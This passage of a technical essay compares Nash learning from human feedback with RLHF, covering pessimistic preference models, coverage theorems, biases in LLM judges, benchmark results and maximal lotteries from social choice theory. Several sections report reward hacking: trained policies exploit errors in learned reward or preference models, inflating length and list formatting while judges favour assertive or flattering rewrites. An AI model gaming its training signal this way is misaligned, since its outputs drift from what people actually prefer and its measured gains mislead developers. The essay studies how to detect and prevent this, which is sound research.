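Pessimism about rewards does not fail in this way. The developer assumes the lowest plausible score for each response, relative to a fixed baseline. A response absent from the data gets a low score because no data rules out a low score, and a policy that maximizes reward can avoid that response without losing anything. In the preference game, ignorance about U counts against the policy both when it answers U and when its opponent does. Avoiding U removes only the first risk, so the policy has to answer U some of the time to hedge against the second.

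Gupta and colleagues credit Cui and Du, among others, with proving that plain pessimism converges to the right solution if the data allow a comparison between that solution and every possible response, a condition called unilateral coverage. No policy in the example satisfies this condition, and it cannot realistically be met for language models because their possible responses vastly outnumber any set of annotations.

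### An opponent confined to familiar responses

As a remedy, Gupta and colleagues propose limiting the opponent to responses that the data cover well, while the policy can still choose any response. In the three-response game, the opponent can then answer only A or B. A policy that always answers A ties with A and beats B, so its win rate is at least one half. Moving any probability to U lowers this guarantee, because U always loses to A under some function in F. The policy therefore always answers A.

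The remedy also helps in the second case with H, provided that H's 0.51 was a guess based on little data. If F includes both the estimate and the true value of 0.10, answering H guarantees at most 0.10, while answering A guarantees 0.50.

A language model has too many possible responses to classify each as covered or uncovered, so the general definition applies to policies. The data policy is the one that generated the responses in the comparison data. A set of policies is covered if, for any two policies in it and any two preference functions in F, the functions' mean squared disagreement on the policies' responses is at most C times their mean squared disagreement on pairs from the data policy. C is at least 1, and a larger C allows opponents that differ more from the data policy. For example, C = 4 allows every policy that never makes a response more than twice as likely as the data policy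 does.

Gupta and colleagues then prove that the restricted pessimistic policy π_r satisfies, against every covered policy π,

P(π_r ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε)

Here P is the true preference function, and C is the coverage limit just described. ε bounds the average absolute difference between the win probabilities that any two functions in F assign to pairs drawn from the data policy. More annotations shrink F, which lowers ε, and the guarantee approaches one half.

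The proof uses a benchmark: the equilibrium of the true game when both players must be covered. Under the true preferences, this benchmark wins at least half the time against every covered opponent. Replacing the truth with some other function in F can lower that figure only by as much as the two functions disagree on covered pairs, and the definition of coverage limits the disagreement. The restricted pessimistic policy has the best worst case of all policies, so its worst case is at least as good as the benchmark's. (The factor of 2 comes from a loose step. A squared difference between two probabilities never exceeds the difference itself, and using that fact directly gives 1/2 − √(Cε).)

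The guarantee is informative only when the data are very good. With C at 4 and ε at 0.01, meaning the plausible functions differ by at most one percentage point on average, the policy is guaranteed a win rate of only 10%. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises this to 37%, and a guarantee of 45% needs an ε of about 0.00016. The guarantee falls to zero once Cε reaches 1/16. Trained language models often depart from their starting point by far more than a factor of two, so the covered set may exclude the most interesting competitors, such as a well-trained RLHF policy. The covered set can be larger than the likelihood ratios suggest if the preference functions depend on a few shared features of the responses, because comparisons of some texts then determine the preferences about others.

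Three gaps remain even where the numbers are favourable. The first is that the guarantee does not compare the policy with responses outside the data, so a policy can satisfy it and still miss an excellent response. Gupta and colleagues found signs of this problem when they solved small three-response games by exhaustive search. Pessimism worked well when the rarely sampled response deserved little weight. When the true equilibrium favoured that response, pessimism was less useful, and a few comparisons could be enough for the method without it to weight the response correctly.

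The theorem also requires F to contain the true preference function. The five models that Formenti and colleagues trained give an idea of how reliably agreement among plausible models indicates the truth. On held-out comparisons, the ensemble contradicted the judge 24.3% of the time overall and 40.6% of the time in the tenth where the models disagreed most, so disagreement was a sign of unreliable estimates. But in the tenth where the models agreed most, the ensemble still contradicted the judge 8% of the time. The models were small, and the judge was a language model whose verdicts may be mistaken.

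Finally, the theorem concerns an exact solution that nobody can compute for a language model. The practical algorithm, P3O, replaces the covered set with a KL penalty that pulls the opponent towards the data policy. It replaces F with a second learner, a preference model that adjusts during training to lower the policy's win rate and is penalized for moving away from the best fit. P3O also maximizes an upper bound on the intended objective, which need not maximize the objective. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply to P3O, and evidence that P3O works has to come from training runs. Gupta and colleagues also built a version for Bradley-Terry reward models, so developers can have this kind of protection without a general preference model.

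### Biases that the labels share

Pessimism addresses uncertainty about the preference function, but it has no effect on a systematic preference in the labels, because every function that fits the data well will reproduce it. This matters for NLHF because developers often use a language model as the judge, either to label training comparisons or to supply preference probabilities directly.

Such judges are easily swayed by style when they compare two responses side by side. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two responses a judge preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts, and asked the judge again. The judges switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time. When the same judges scored each response separately on a scale from 1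 to 7, the rewriting reversed the order only about 9% of the time.

A second test used pairs of responses that followed their formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. When the judges scored each response separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge. When they compared the two side by side, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt offered that option. The second case with H is most sensitive to this kind of error, where style pushes a comparison that should be close to even past one half.

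The experiments tested three features of style on four open models from two families, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. The gap between 35% and 9% also does not measure the difference between NLHF and RLHF, because Tripathi and colleagues tested prompted judges and did not train a preference model or a reward model. A reward model scores each response by itself, but it learns those scores from pairwise labels, so if the labels favour an assertive tone, the scores will too.

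More recent evidence shows that the problem extends to larger, closed models. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Ten of the twelve chose the longer response more often than people did. The judges also tended to favour whichever response came first, and many favoured responses from their own model family. This last bias could matter when a developer trains a policy against a judge built from the same base model. The strength of these biases varied with the language and the quality the judge was asked to assess.

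Asking the judge for a reason does not reliably expose such errors. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges could give explanations that supported their verdicts even when the verdicts contradicted the human annotators. A developer can reduce position bias by presenting every pair in both orders and averaging the results. This did not prevent rewriting from changing 35% of the verdicts in Tripathi and colleagues' tests, and it does not correct a bias toward longer responses, because the same response is longer in both orders.

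## What training experiments show about overoptimization

Gupta and colleagues tracked the learned model's estimates and an outside judge's verdicts throughout training for five methods, including a Nash method and ordinary reward maximization. Their experiments therefore provide more direct evidence on reward hacking than the original NLHF proposal, which compared finished policies.

### Five methods on two tasks

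Gupta and colleagues used two tasks, and for each they fitted the reward model and the preference model to the same human comparisons. The first was the Reddit summarization task that Munos and colleagues had used. Its policy was a T5 model (an older Google language model) with 770 million parameters, and the reward and preference models had 3 billion each. Developers often make the learned model larger than the policy in the hope that it will be harder to exploit. The second task was to write an assistant's next reply in a conversation. Its policy and both learned models were based on Google's PaLM and had 8 billion parameters each. Gemini 1.5 Flash, another Google model, judged each policy's responses against the reference policy's.

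| Method | Learned signal | Opponent during training | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | No separate model | None | No |
| REINFORCE | Reward model | None | No |
| Nash-EMA | Preference model | Moving average of past policies | No |
| PRPO | Reward model | Moving average of past policies | Yes |
| P3O | Preference model | Moving average of past policies | Yes |

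REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes high-reward responses more likely, so it represents ordinary RLHF here. P3O is the pessimistic algorithm described earlier, and PRPO is its reward-based version.

The researchers tuned every method for its best result with Gemini, which for REINFORCE and DPO meant a strong KL penalty. The comparison therefore shows how each method performs after a developer has taken care to prevent hacking. With less careful tuning, the ordinary methods would presumably look worse.

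On summarization, DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA all reached lower win rates than the two pessimistic methods, and DPO's win rate fell substantially with prolonged training. Yet the training objective rose steadily for every method, including those whose win rates, as judged by Gemini, had stopped improving. Nash-EMA's plateau was probably due to preference hacking, meaning that the policy kept improving by the preference model's estimates but not by Gemini's. There was still room to improve, since P3O started from the same preference model and reached a higher win rate.

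Summaries from the three ordinary methods became clearly longer than those in the dataset, while summaries from the pessimistic methods, P3O and PRPO, settled at the average length of the ones annotators had preferred. On the helpfulness task, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA produced responses about 40 to 50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO. REINFORCE formatted nearly all of its responses as lists and Nash-EMA formatted over half that way, while the pessimistic methods stayed closer to the rate in the data.

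The Nash method clearly did better than REINFORCE on only one style measure, the share of lists. Training against an improving opponent might help explain this, because a list gains no advantage over an opponent that already writes lists. But if the preference model favours the longer of two equally good answers, adding a little more text wins against an answer of any length, and self-play can keep making both players' answers longer until the model stops favouring longer answers.

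### What pessimism added

Nash-EMA and REINFORCE differ in their learned model, their payoff and whether they have an opponent, so any gap between them has several possible causes. Nash-EMA and P3O are closer to each other. In these experiments, Gupta and colleagues switched off the extra pull on P3O's opponent toward the data policy, because the data policy and the reference policy were already similar. If P3O's preference model were also frozen, the method would be essentially Nash-EMA, in which a policy competes with an average of its past versions under a KL penalty. The main remaining difference is that P3O's preference model can change to disfavor the policy's outputs, and with that difference the summaries stopped getting longer. This result is awkward for advocates of NLHF, since both methods had the equilibrium objective but only P3O resisted overoptimization.

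PRPO avoided the same inflation with a reward model, so resistance did not depend on having a general preference model. PRPO still resembles NLHF, however, because it converts scores into win probabilities and trains against past policies, so its payoff is capped and its opponent improves. P3O did better than PRPO when Gemini judged the responses, which Gupta and colleagues interpret as an advantage of general preference models. They may be right, but Gemini also compares responses side by side, and a preference model may learn preferences specific to that format more easily than a reward model can.

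*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) covers a combination missing from that experiment, a pessimistic reward model with ordinary reward maximization and no opponent. Its experiments used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, training on an ordinary reward model led to reward hacking. Training on the pessimistic reward model reportedly did not, and it produced good policies at a large KL divergence from the reference policy. If that result holds elsewhere, a pessimistic reward model can prevent reward hacking without an equilibrium objective.

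Researchers working on Nash methods have also begun to treat the preference model as the weak point. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) object that NLHF methods take the learned preferences as ground truth, and so can settle on responses whose leads are too narrow to distinguish from noise. Response H from the earlier example, with an estimated win probability of 0.51 against both rivals, is one such response. The paper's policy plays against the worst-case opponent and the worst-case preference function within a set distance of the estimates. This distance is the KL divergence between the original and altered win probabilities, summed over all pairs.

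In the example with H, and without a KL penalty on the policies, a distance of 0.005 lets an estimate near one half move by about five points in either direction. The plain equilibrium always answers H. The robust policy answers H 60% of the time and A 40% of the time, which hedges against the error but still favors H, the poor response. The method also treats a change to any pair's estimate the same way, whether a thousand annotators labelled the pair or none did, so it protects better against errors in narrow leads than against confident estimates based on little or no data.

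On the Reddit summarization task, outside language-model judges preferred the robust policy to Nash-MD in five of six configurations. Ahmed and colleagues say their experiments illustrate the method and do not verify any guarantee. The wins over Nash-MD suggest that the standard Nash method could be improved, but they don't show how either method compares with RLHF.

### The judge's taste for length

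Nash-EMA did best on the helpfulness task, where its win rate against the reference policy was similar to those of the pessimistic methods. P3O and PRPO beat every other baseline head-to-head on both tasks, but they did not beat Nash-EMA on helpfulness. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the judge, Gemini, which favoured long answers full of lists, as did the preference model used in training. When they asked for responses that were both helpful and concise, the win rates of P3O and PRPO against Nash-EMA rose sharply.

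Some invented figures show how a modest bias can hide a difference between two methods. Suppose Nash-EMA's answers are longer than P3O's, and readers who ignored length would prefer P3O's 57% of the time. A preference for length that multiplied the odds of the longer answer by 1.33 would lower P3O's win rate to 50%. An instruction to value concision that shifted the odds equally far the other way would raise it to 64%. A developer who saw only the 50% and 64% results could not tell that the unbiased rate was 57%, or even that it lay between them.

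The concise-judge result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, because it uses a criterion that shorter answers meet more easily and doesn't measure what people would have chosen. The summarization results are stronger evidence. There, the pessimistic methods matched the length of the summaries annotators preferred and still won more often with an unmodified judge, though Gemini was still the only judge. Human judges, or comparisons between answers of equal length, would provide better evidence on both tasks.

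### Benchmark gains for newer Nash methods

Most later papers on Nash methods report scores on public benchmarks. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) introduced INPO, one of the standard algorithms. Each round, INPO samples pairs of responses from the current policy, uses a preference oracle to pick the better response in each pair, and updates the policy on those choices. It needs only a binary choice for each pair, and it avoids the blended opponent that makes Nash-MD awkward to run.

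Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, extend the idea to a game with more than two players. In practice, their method (MNPO) has the policy compete with a weighted set of its own earlier versions. They trained MNPO for three rounds from Gemma-2-9B-it, an open Google model. They then compared it on three benchmarks, all judged by GPT-5-mini, with INPO, SPPO (another self-play method), DPO, and SimPO (a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference policy).

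| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard, win rate | MT-Bench, score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15% | 44.97% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35% | 45.63% | 6.87 |
| SimPO | 55.16% | 45.04% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 55.97% | 43.89% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09% | 48.03% | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.27% | 52.26% | 7.03 |

The two Nash methods at the bottom lead on every benchmark, but mostly by small margins. INPO beats DPO by 1.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.4 on Arena-Hard. The standard error of a single win rate near one half is about 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts, and about 2.2 on Arena-Hard, which has 500. The error on the difference between two methods should be somewhat smaller because they answer the same prompts. SPPO, which also trains by self-play, scored below the starting model on Arena-Hard.

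MNPO leads INPO by 4.2 points on Arena-Hard, the largest gap between neighbouring methods near the top of the table. Wu and colleagues report the ordinary win rate for that benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, where they report a win rate adjusted for answer length, the lead is only 1.2 points. Longer answers could explain the difference, but so could the different prompts. GPT-5 scored only 41.4% on Arena-Hard in the same evaluation, behind the 9-billion-parameter starting model. Wu and colleagues mention MNPO's win over GPT-5 as a surprising success, but it more likely means that this benchmark and judge reward something other than general quality.

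The training signal is a deeper reason to doubt that these scores support equilibrium objectives. Wu and colleagues present MNPO as a way to handle preferences that form cycles, but they used ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, to decide which response in each pair was better. A reward model cannot produce cycles, so apart from ties and the KL penalty, the equilibrium of this game is the response with the highest score, which reward maximization would also choose. The choice of opponents, the form of the loss and the tuning are more plausible sources of MNPO's gains than a richer model of preference, which the training did not use.

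The scores also do not show whether the policies exploited ArmoRM. GPT-5-mini comes from a different developer, so a policy that had learned only errors peculiar to ArmoRM should gain nothing from them. But a policy that had learned errors the two models share would still score higher. In the helpfulness experiment of Gupta and colleagues, for example, the preference model and the outside judge both favored long lists. Length control removes the bias toward length from one of the three benchmarks, but it does not correct for an assertive tone, which swayed the judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested.

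The gains nearly vanish on tests with fixed answers, which need no judge. Across seven tests of instruction following, knowledge and common sense, INPO averaged 70.25 and the starting model 70.28. MNPO averaged 71.08, but nearly all of its gain came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the scores correspond to ten more correct answers out of 198. MNPO was also the only method to score above zero on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, where it solved one problem out of 30. That problem accounts for most of its one-point lead over INPO in the average for mathematics and coding.

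These tests can at least detect damage from training. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Training with SimPO lowered the model's score from 70.75 to 63.40, while training with INPO, MNPO or DPO left it within half a point of where it started. DPO does not use an equilibrium objective, so such an objective was not necessary to avoid the drop. One possible cause of the drop is that SimPO has no reference policy.

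The main results describe policies after training and include no curve of proxy quality against true quality. However, Wu and colleagues found that gradually raising β, the parameter that governs regularization in their method, reduced "training degradation". Multiplayer Nash training can evidently make a policy worse if a developer doesn't adjust it along the way, though the cause may not be exploitation of the reward model, ArmoRM.

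### Robustness in risk-sensitive games

An average win rate can hide prompts and opponents on which a policy does badly. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a risk-sensitive preference game, which gives bad outcomes more weight than a plain average does. One version uses conditional value at risk, the average over only the worst outcomes. Suppose one response wins with probability 0.7 against each of four rivals, and another wins with probability 0.9 against three of them and 0.1 against the fourth. Both average 0.7, but if only the worst quarter counts, the first scores 0.7 and the second scores 0.1.

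Horwitz and colleagues trained policies on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired responses with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. In the main robustness tests, a policy won a comparison only if a language-model judge preferred its response and a second model rated that response safer. The opponents were five variants of the starting model and three models from other families. On the worst eighth of randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive policy won 37.1% of comparisons and its ordinary counterpart won 27.1%. On prompts where the safety and preference labels conflicted, they won 40.3% and 33.8%, respectively.

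These results are encouraging, but they come from samples of 100, so the worst eighth is only 12 or 13 cases. On randomly chosen prompts, the reported spreads are 9.5 points for the risk-sensitive policy and 12.3 for the ordinary one, about as large as the difference between the two policies. The gain also depends on the setting. Over the worst quarter of prompts, the best of five risk-sensitive settings beat the ordinary policy by an average of 5.0 points across the four types of prompt, while three of the others beat it by less than one point.

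Another comparison in the same results shows how much can depend on the details of a training run. A downloaded model that another team had trained with EGPO, a risk-neutral Nash algorithm, won 4.8% on the worst eighth of random prompts. The version that Horwitz and colleagues retrained with the same objective won 27.9%. That gap is more than twice as large as the one they attribute to risk sensitivity.

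Their paper links robustness to reward hacking by treating it as a sign of hacking when a policy's performance drops sharply on held-out types of prompt, against other opponents, or according to preference models not used in training. However, those preference models were trained on the same dataset and would share any bias in its labels. The robustness tables compare Nash-type policies with one another and with the starting model, but include no policy trained on a reward model. They can therefore help a developer choose among Nash methods, but not decide whether to use one at all.

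### What a clean test needs

To isolate the effect of the objective, experimenters would need to know the true preferences. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton made this possible for reward models by using a large "gold" model in place of the annotators. They trained smaller models on its labels and used the gold model to score the policy's outputs. The same design would work for NLHF.

1. Choose a gold preference function and use it to label one fixed set of response pairs.
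2. Train a reward model and a preference model on those labels, from the same base model and at the same size, and report the accuracy of both on held-out pairs.
3. Train policies from the same starting point with the same algorithm and computing budget, changing only the objective.
4. Save each policy at regular intervals, and record its KL divergence from the reference policy, its win rate by its own learned model and its win rate by the gold preference.
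5. Compare the policies at equal KL divergence, and repeat the whole procedure with fresh labels and different amounts of data.

The choice of gold preference can bias the comparison. A gold preference built from a single score per response would favour the reward model, as in the toy setting of Formenti and colleagues, and one with strong cycles would favour the preference model. A fair experiment would include both kinds and report their results separately.

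Comparing only RLHF with full NLHF would also leave the cause of any difference unclear. Adding two intermediate versions would allow most of the arguments for the equilibrium objective to be tested separately.

| Learned model | Payoff | Opponent | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Score | None | |
| Reward model | Win probability | Reference policy | A ceiling on the payoff |
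| Reward model | Win probability | Current policy | An opponent that improves |
| Preference model | Win probability | Current policy | General preferences |

Setting the same penalty weight τ for every policy would not equalize their KL divergence from the reference policy. In the 60/40 electorate with τ at 0.1, the divergence is about 0.92 for the RLHF policy and about 0.30 for the equilibrium policy. The Nash method could therefore look more resistant to reward hacking merely because it had optimized less.

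Equal divergence is not a complete safeguard either. On summarization, REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference policy than P3O and PRPO did, and still inflated its summaries. A large change in style can add little divergence. If the reference policy writes lists 30% of the time, a policy that always writes them, with the same distribution of lists, has a divergence of only log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. The test therefore has to track the gold win rate directly throughout the run.

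The results would also need careful interpretation, because a policy can have a less inflated learned signal and still be slightly worse. Suppose that at the same divergence, an RLHF policy wins 90% of comparisons with the reference policy as judged by its reward model and 70% as judged by the gold preference, while a Nash policy wins 78% as judged by its preference model and 68% as judged by the gold preference. The Nash policy's learned signal overstates its gold win rate by 10 points rather than 20, but its gold win rate is 2 points lower, so the same results could be cited for or against NLHF. A reduction in reward hacking would matter most to a developer if the gold win rate also peaked higher or kept rising for longer.

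The published experiments satisfy parts of this design. Wu and colleagues used one learned signal in their training framework but had no gold preference. In their language-model experiments, Gupta and colleagues fitted both kinds of learned model to the same comparisons and followed the policies through training, but they tuned the penalties separately and used Gemini as the judge. They also ran small games with three responses and known true preferences, repeating each setting ten times with 500 sampled pairs. All the policies in those games came from versions of the equilibrium objective, with and without pessimism. It would be easy to add a policy that maximizes a reward model fitted to the same 500 pairs, but three responses cannot reproduce the wide range of unfamiliar text in which a language model can learn to exploit errors during training.

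## The case that a mixed strategy represents disagreeing annotators

The second claim made for NLHF is that a mixed strategy reflects disagreement better than one top-scoring answer. This claim would matter even if the preference model contained no errors. Munos and colleagues support the claim with one example, but there is a more general argument from social choice theory.

### Three types of annotator

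The example has three responses, y1, y2 and y3, and three types of annotator. Type 1 prefers y2 to y1, type 2 prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 prefers y3 to y2. Each type is indifferent on every other pair and picks each response half the time. Type 1's preferences make sense if these annotators place y3 between y1 and y2, but too close to either to tell the difference. Otherwise, being indifferent between y3 and each of the others should mean having no preference between y1 and y2. If the same holds for the other types, the favourites are y2 for type 1, y1 for type 2 and y3 for type 3.

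Type 1 makes up 1/3 − e of the population, and the other two types make up 1/3 + e/2 each. The probability that a random annotator picks y2 over y1 counts all of type 1 and half of everyone else:

(1/3 − e) + ½ · (2/3 + e) = 2/3 − e/2

The same method gives 2/3 + e/4 for y1 over y3 and for y3 over y2. When e is small, all three probabilities are above one half, so the preferences form a majority cycle.

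As before, each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins, measured as the excess over one half, are 1/6 − e/2 for y2 over y1 and 1/6 + e/4 for the other two pairs. They add up to one half, so doubling them gives probabilities of 1/3 + e/2 each for y1 and y2, and 1/3 − e for y3.

A reward model ranks the responses by Borda score. If all pairs are equally common, the scores are 1/2 + 3e/8 for y1, 1/2 − 3e/8 for y2 and 1/2 for y3. A policy that maximizes reward therefore always outputs y1 when e is positive and y2 when e is negative. The table shows both cases for 600 annotators, with percentages in the order y1, y2, y3. The rows with a penalty assume a reference policy that gives each response probability one third.

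| | 194 annotators of type 1 (e = 0.01) | 206 annotators of type 1 (e = −0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy, no penalty | 33.8, 33.8, 32.3 | 32.8, 32.8, 34.3 |
| Reward maximization, no penalty | 100, 0, 0 | 0, 100, 0 |
| Reward maximization, τ = 0.008 | 73, 6, 21 | 6, 73, 21 |
| Reward maximization, τ = 0.1 | 37, 30, 33 | 30, 37, 33 |

Munos and colleagues count the equilibrium's smooth response as an advantage. The two columns differ by only twelve type 1 annotators, which could easily be chance. If a developer recruited 600 people at random from an evenly divided population, the number of type 1 annotators would have a standard deviation of about 12. A chance difference of that size can completely change the policy that reward maximization produces, while the equilibrium moves by a percentage point or two.

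The mixture also treats the types more evenly. A policy that always answers y1 gives type 2 its favourite response and type 1 its least favourite. Under an even mixture, each type gets its favourite a third of the time and its least favourite a third of the time. In general, though, the equilibrium's weights need not match the sizes of the groups.

The contrast is much weaker with a KL penalty. At a τ of 0.1, reward maximization also gives a nearly even mixture, and the twelve annotators barely change it. But that mixture comes from the reference policy. If the reference policy answered y1 nine times in ten, the trained policy would answer y1 about as often.

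The equilibrium is also not smooth in general. With only two responses, it always gives the one that more than half of annotators prefer, as *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) illustrates. A shift in support from 49% to 51% therefore moves a response's probability from 0% to 100%. With a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability and a τ of 0.008, the same shift moves it from 22% to 78%.

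### A language model as a voting rule

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general argument that preference training acts as a voting rule that can use chance, because it turns a population's preferences into a probability distribution over responses to any given prompt. Developers could therefore choose a training method the way social choice theorists choose a voting rule, by deciding which axioms, or formal properties, it should satisfy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend the maximal lottery. They prove that the NLHF objective produces it even when some annotators are indifferent, provided that those annotators pick at random when they have to choose.

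Their main example is the 60/40 electorate with colours in place of letters. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. As before, reward maximization picks the majority's second choice, red. This violates majority consistency, which requires a majority's first choice to win, and Condorcet consistency, which requires a Condorcet winner to win. If green is removed, reward maximization switches to blue, even though nobody ranks green first.

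Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat this as a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which they define as requiring that the choice between two options depend only on how people rank those two. The maximal lottery picks blue with or without green. More generally, removing a response with zero probability doesn't change the lottery.

However, maximal lotteries do not always satisfy that definition. In the earlier cycle of 100 annotators, 60 prefer A to B. If A and B are the only options, the equilibrium policy always answers A. When C is added, it answers A a quarter of the time and B half the time, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Maura-Rivero and colleagues claim independence only "in a probabilistic sense", a phrase that refers to a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt.

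That theorem addresses Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no deterministic method of ranking three or more options can satisfy independence, respect unanimous preferences, and prevent any one person from dictating the ranking. Brandl and Brandt let people rank lotteries as well as single options. Under certain assumptions about those rankings, exactly one method satisfies independence and unanimity while treating everyone equally, and it ranks the maximal lottery first. Independence here means that society's preference between two lotteries over A and B does not depend on C, although adding C can still change which lottery comes first overall. The theorem also requires people to have preferences between lotteries, which annotators who compare single responses never report.

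Other researchers have reported that RLHF does satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain that the name covers two different properties. The other version, due to Luce, requires the ratio between two options' probabilities to stay the same whatever else is available. Suppose a model answers "cat" and "dog" equally often, and then "feline" is added and is as popular as "cat". Luce's condition gives each word a third of the probability, so "dog" becomes less likely only because a synonym for "cat" was added.

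### Three experiments with colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested their argument on three copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model. They trained one copy as a reward model, the second against that reward model with PPO, and the third with SPO, the self-play algorithm described earlier. The prompt asked for a favourite colour. For each simulated population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by drawing two colours and a person at random and recording which colour that person preferred.

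| Population | Policy trained on a reward model | Policy trained with SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three rank blue, red, green; two rank red, green, blue | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| The same five people, without green | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | Always green | Each colour about a third of the time |

These results match the theory. In the cycle, each pair of colours appeared about 680 times, so the recorded preference for a pair has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. This noise is enough to give one colour a slightly higher score by chance, and without a KL penalty to prevent it, PPO could learn to choose that colour every time. The same noise would typically move each equilibrium probability by only about three percentage points.

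The cycle is still a weak test of the equilibrium objective. For SPO, the researchers increased the weight on an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over several outputs, and filled a tenth of each batch with colours drawn uniformly at random. They describe the PPO runs as having no entropy regularization. In a symmetric cycle, the equilibrium is an even mixture, which an entropy bonus also favours. A cycle with an equilibrium of 25%, 50% and 25% would have shown whether the objective or the bonus produced the mixture. But the bonus cannot explain the first experiment, where SPO gave nearly all the probability to blue.

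SPO also used no learned preference model and instead looked up each win rate in the dataset. The experiments therefore test whether a language model can reach the equilibrium over three one-word answers when the preferences are known.

In open-ended text, one response is unlikely to beat every other. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore use the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. For a request to summarize the French Revolution, it might contain many good summaries that people disagree about. A maximal lottery never gives a response outside the Smith set. If it did, an opponent could win more than half the time by copying the lottery but replacing each outside response with a draw from the lottery's responses inside the set. This guarantee is weaker when the Smith set is larger, and the definition doesn't limit the set's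 size.

### Merging electorates and grouping similar options

Many voting rules would mix responses in a cycle. For example, a rule that cubes each majority margin before calculating the probabilities would give 10%, 80% and 10% in the 100-annotator cycle, instead of 25%, 50% and 25%. Brandl and colleagues give a reason to prefer the maximal lottery, proving that it is the only rule that satisfies two consistency conditions and some background assumptions such as continuity.

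The first condition, population-consistency, requires that if two separate groups of voters would each accept the same lottery, the combined group should accept it too. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because majority margins, counted in votes, add up when groups merge. A lottery that no opponent beats in either group is therefore also unbeaten in the combined group. For example, if data from annotators in two countries separately leads to the same policy, pooling the data will not rule that policy out.

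The condition does not cover groups that want different lotteries, which is where representation matters most. If 90 of 100 people in one group prefer A to B and 60 of 100 in another prefer B to A, the combined group prefers A by 130 to 70, and B, the second group's majority choice, gets no probability.

The second condition, composition-consistency, concerns similar options. A set of options forms a component if no voter ranks an outside option between its members. The rule must give the same result as choosing first between the component and the other options, then within the component. Suppose response B in the 100-annotator cycle comes in two wordings, B1 and B2, that every annotator ranks next to each other, and 70 annotators prefer B2. A and C each keep a probability of one quarter, and B2 gets all of B's half.

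A reward model does not have this stability. It ranks B first in the 60/40 electorate, but if the developer adds three exact copies of B, it ranks A first. The copies tie with one another, so each version of B wins only 58% of its comparisons, while A wins 60%. The equilibrium policy always answers A, however many copies of B there are.

The two-stage rule can disadvantage minorities, however. In the B1 and B2 example, the policy answers B2 even if all 30 annotators who rank B first prefer B1, because under composition-consistency the whole electorate chooses between the wordings. Another rule, random dictatorship, picks one voter at random and gives that person's favourite. It satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency, because only the people who rank B first decide which wording of B it gives.

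No deterministic rule satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency under the assumptions of Brandl and colleagues. Borda's rule, which an idealized reward model follows, satisfies only population-consistency. The cubing rule satisfies composition-consistency but violates population-consistency when there are at least four options.

The original proof described an electorate by the fraction of voters with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the result to finite numbers of voters and shows that it needs an infinite supply of possible options. With a finite supply of five or more, some other rules satisfy both conditions and sometimes accept lotteries that are not maximal. A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so the uniqueness result does not strictly apply to it. Brandl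 and Brandt state that part of the result still holds approximately, in that any rule satisfying both conditions accepts only lotteries that are close to maximal.

The table compares the maximal lottery with an idealized reward model that has no KL penalty and sees all pairs equally often.

| Property | Maximal lottery | Idealized reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner gets all the probability | Yes | No |
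| A response that everyone likes less than some other response gets none | Yes | Yes |
| Removing a response with no probability changes nothing | Yes | No |
| Adding a response never reverses the order of two others | No | No |
| A lottery that two groups accept remains acceptable when they merge | Yes | Yes |
| Exact duplicates do not affect other responses | Yes | No |
| Near-duplicates have little effect on other responses | No | No |

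### Duplicates and near-duplicates

The last row matters most for text. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, each worded in many ways. The number of wordings per answer in the data depends partly on how developers sampled and filtered responses, not only on what people prefer. Developers can often find and merge exact copies, but two paraphrases usually differ slightly in tone or length, and a few annotators will rank some other answer between them. Halpern and colleagues note that such near-duplicates can change a maximal lottery no matter how similar they are.

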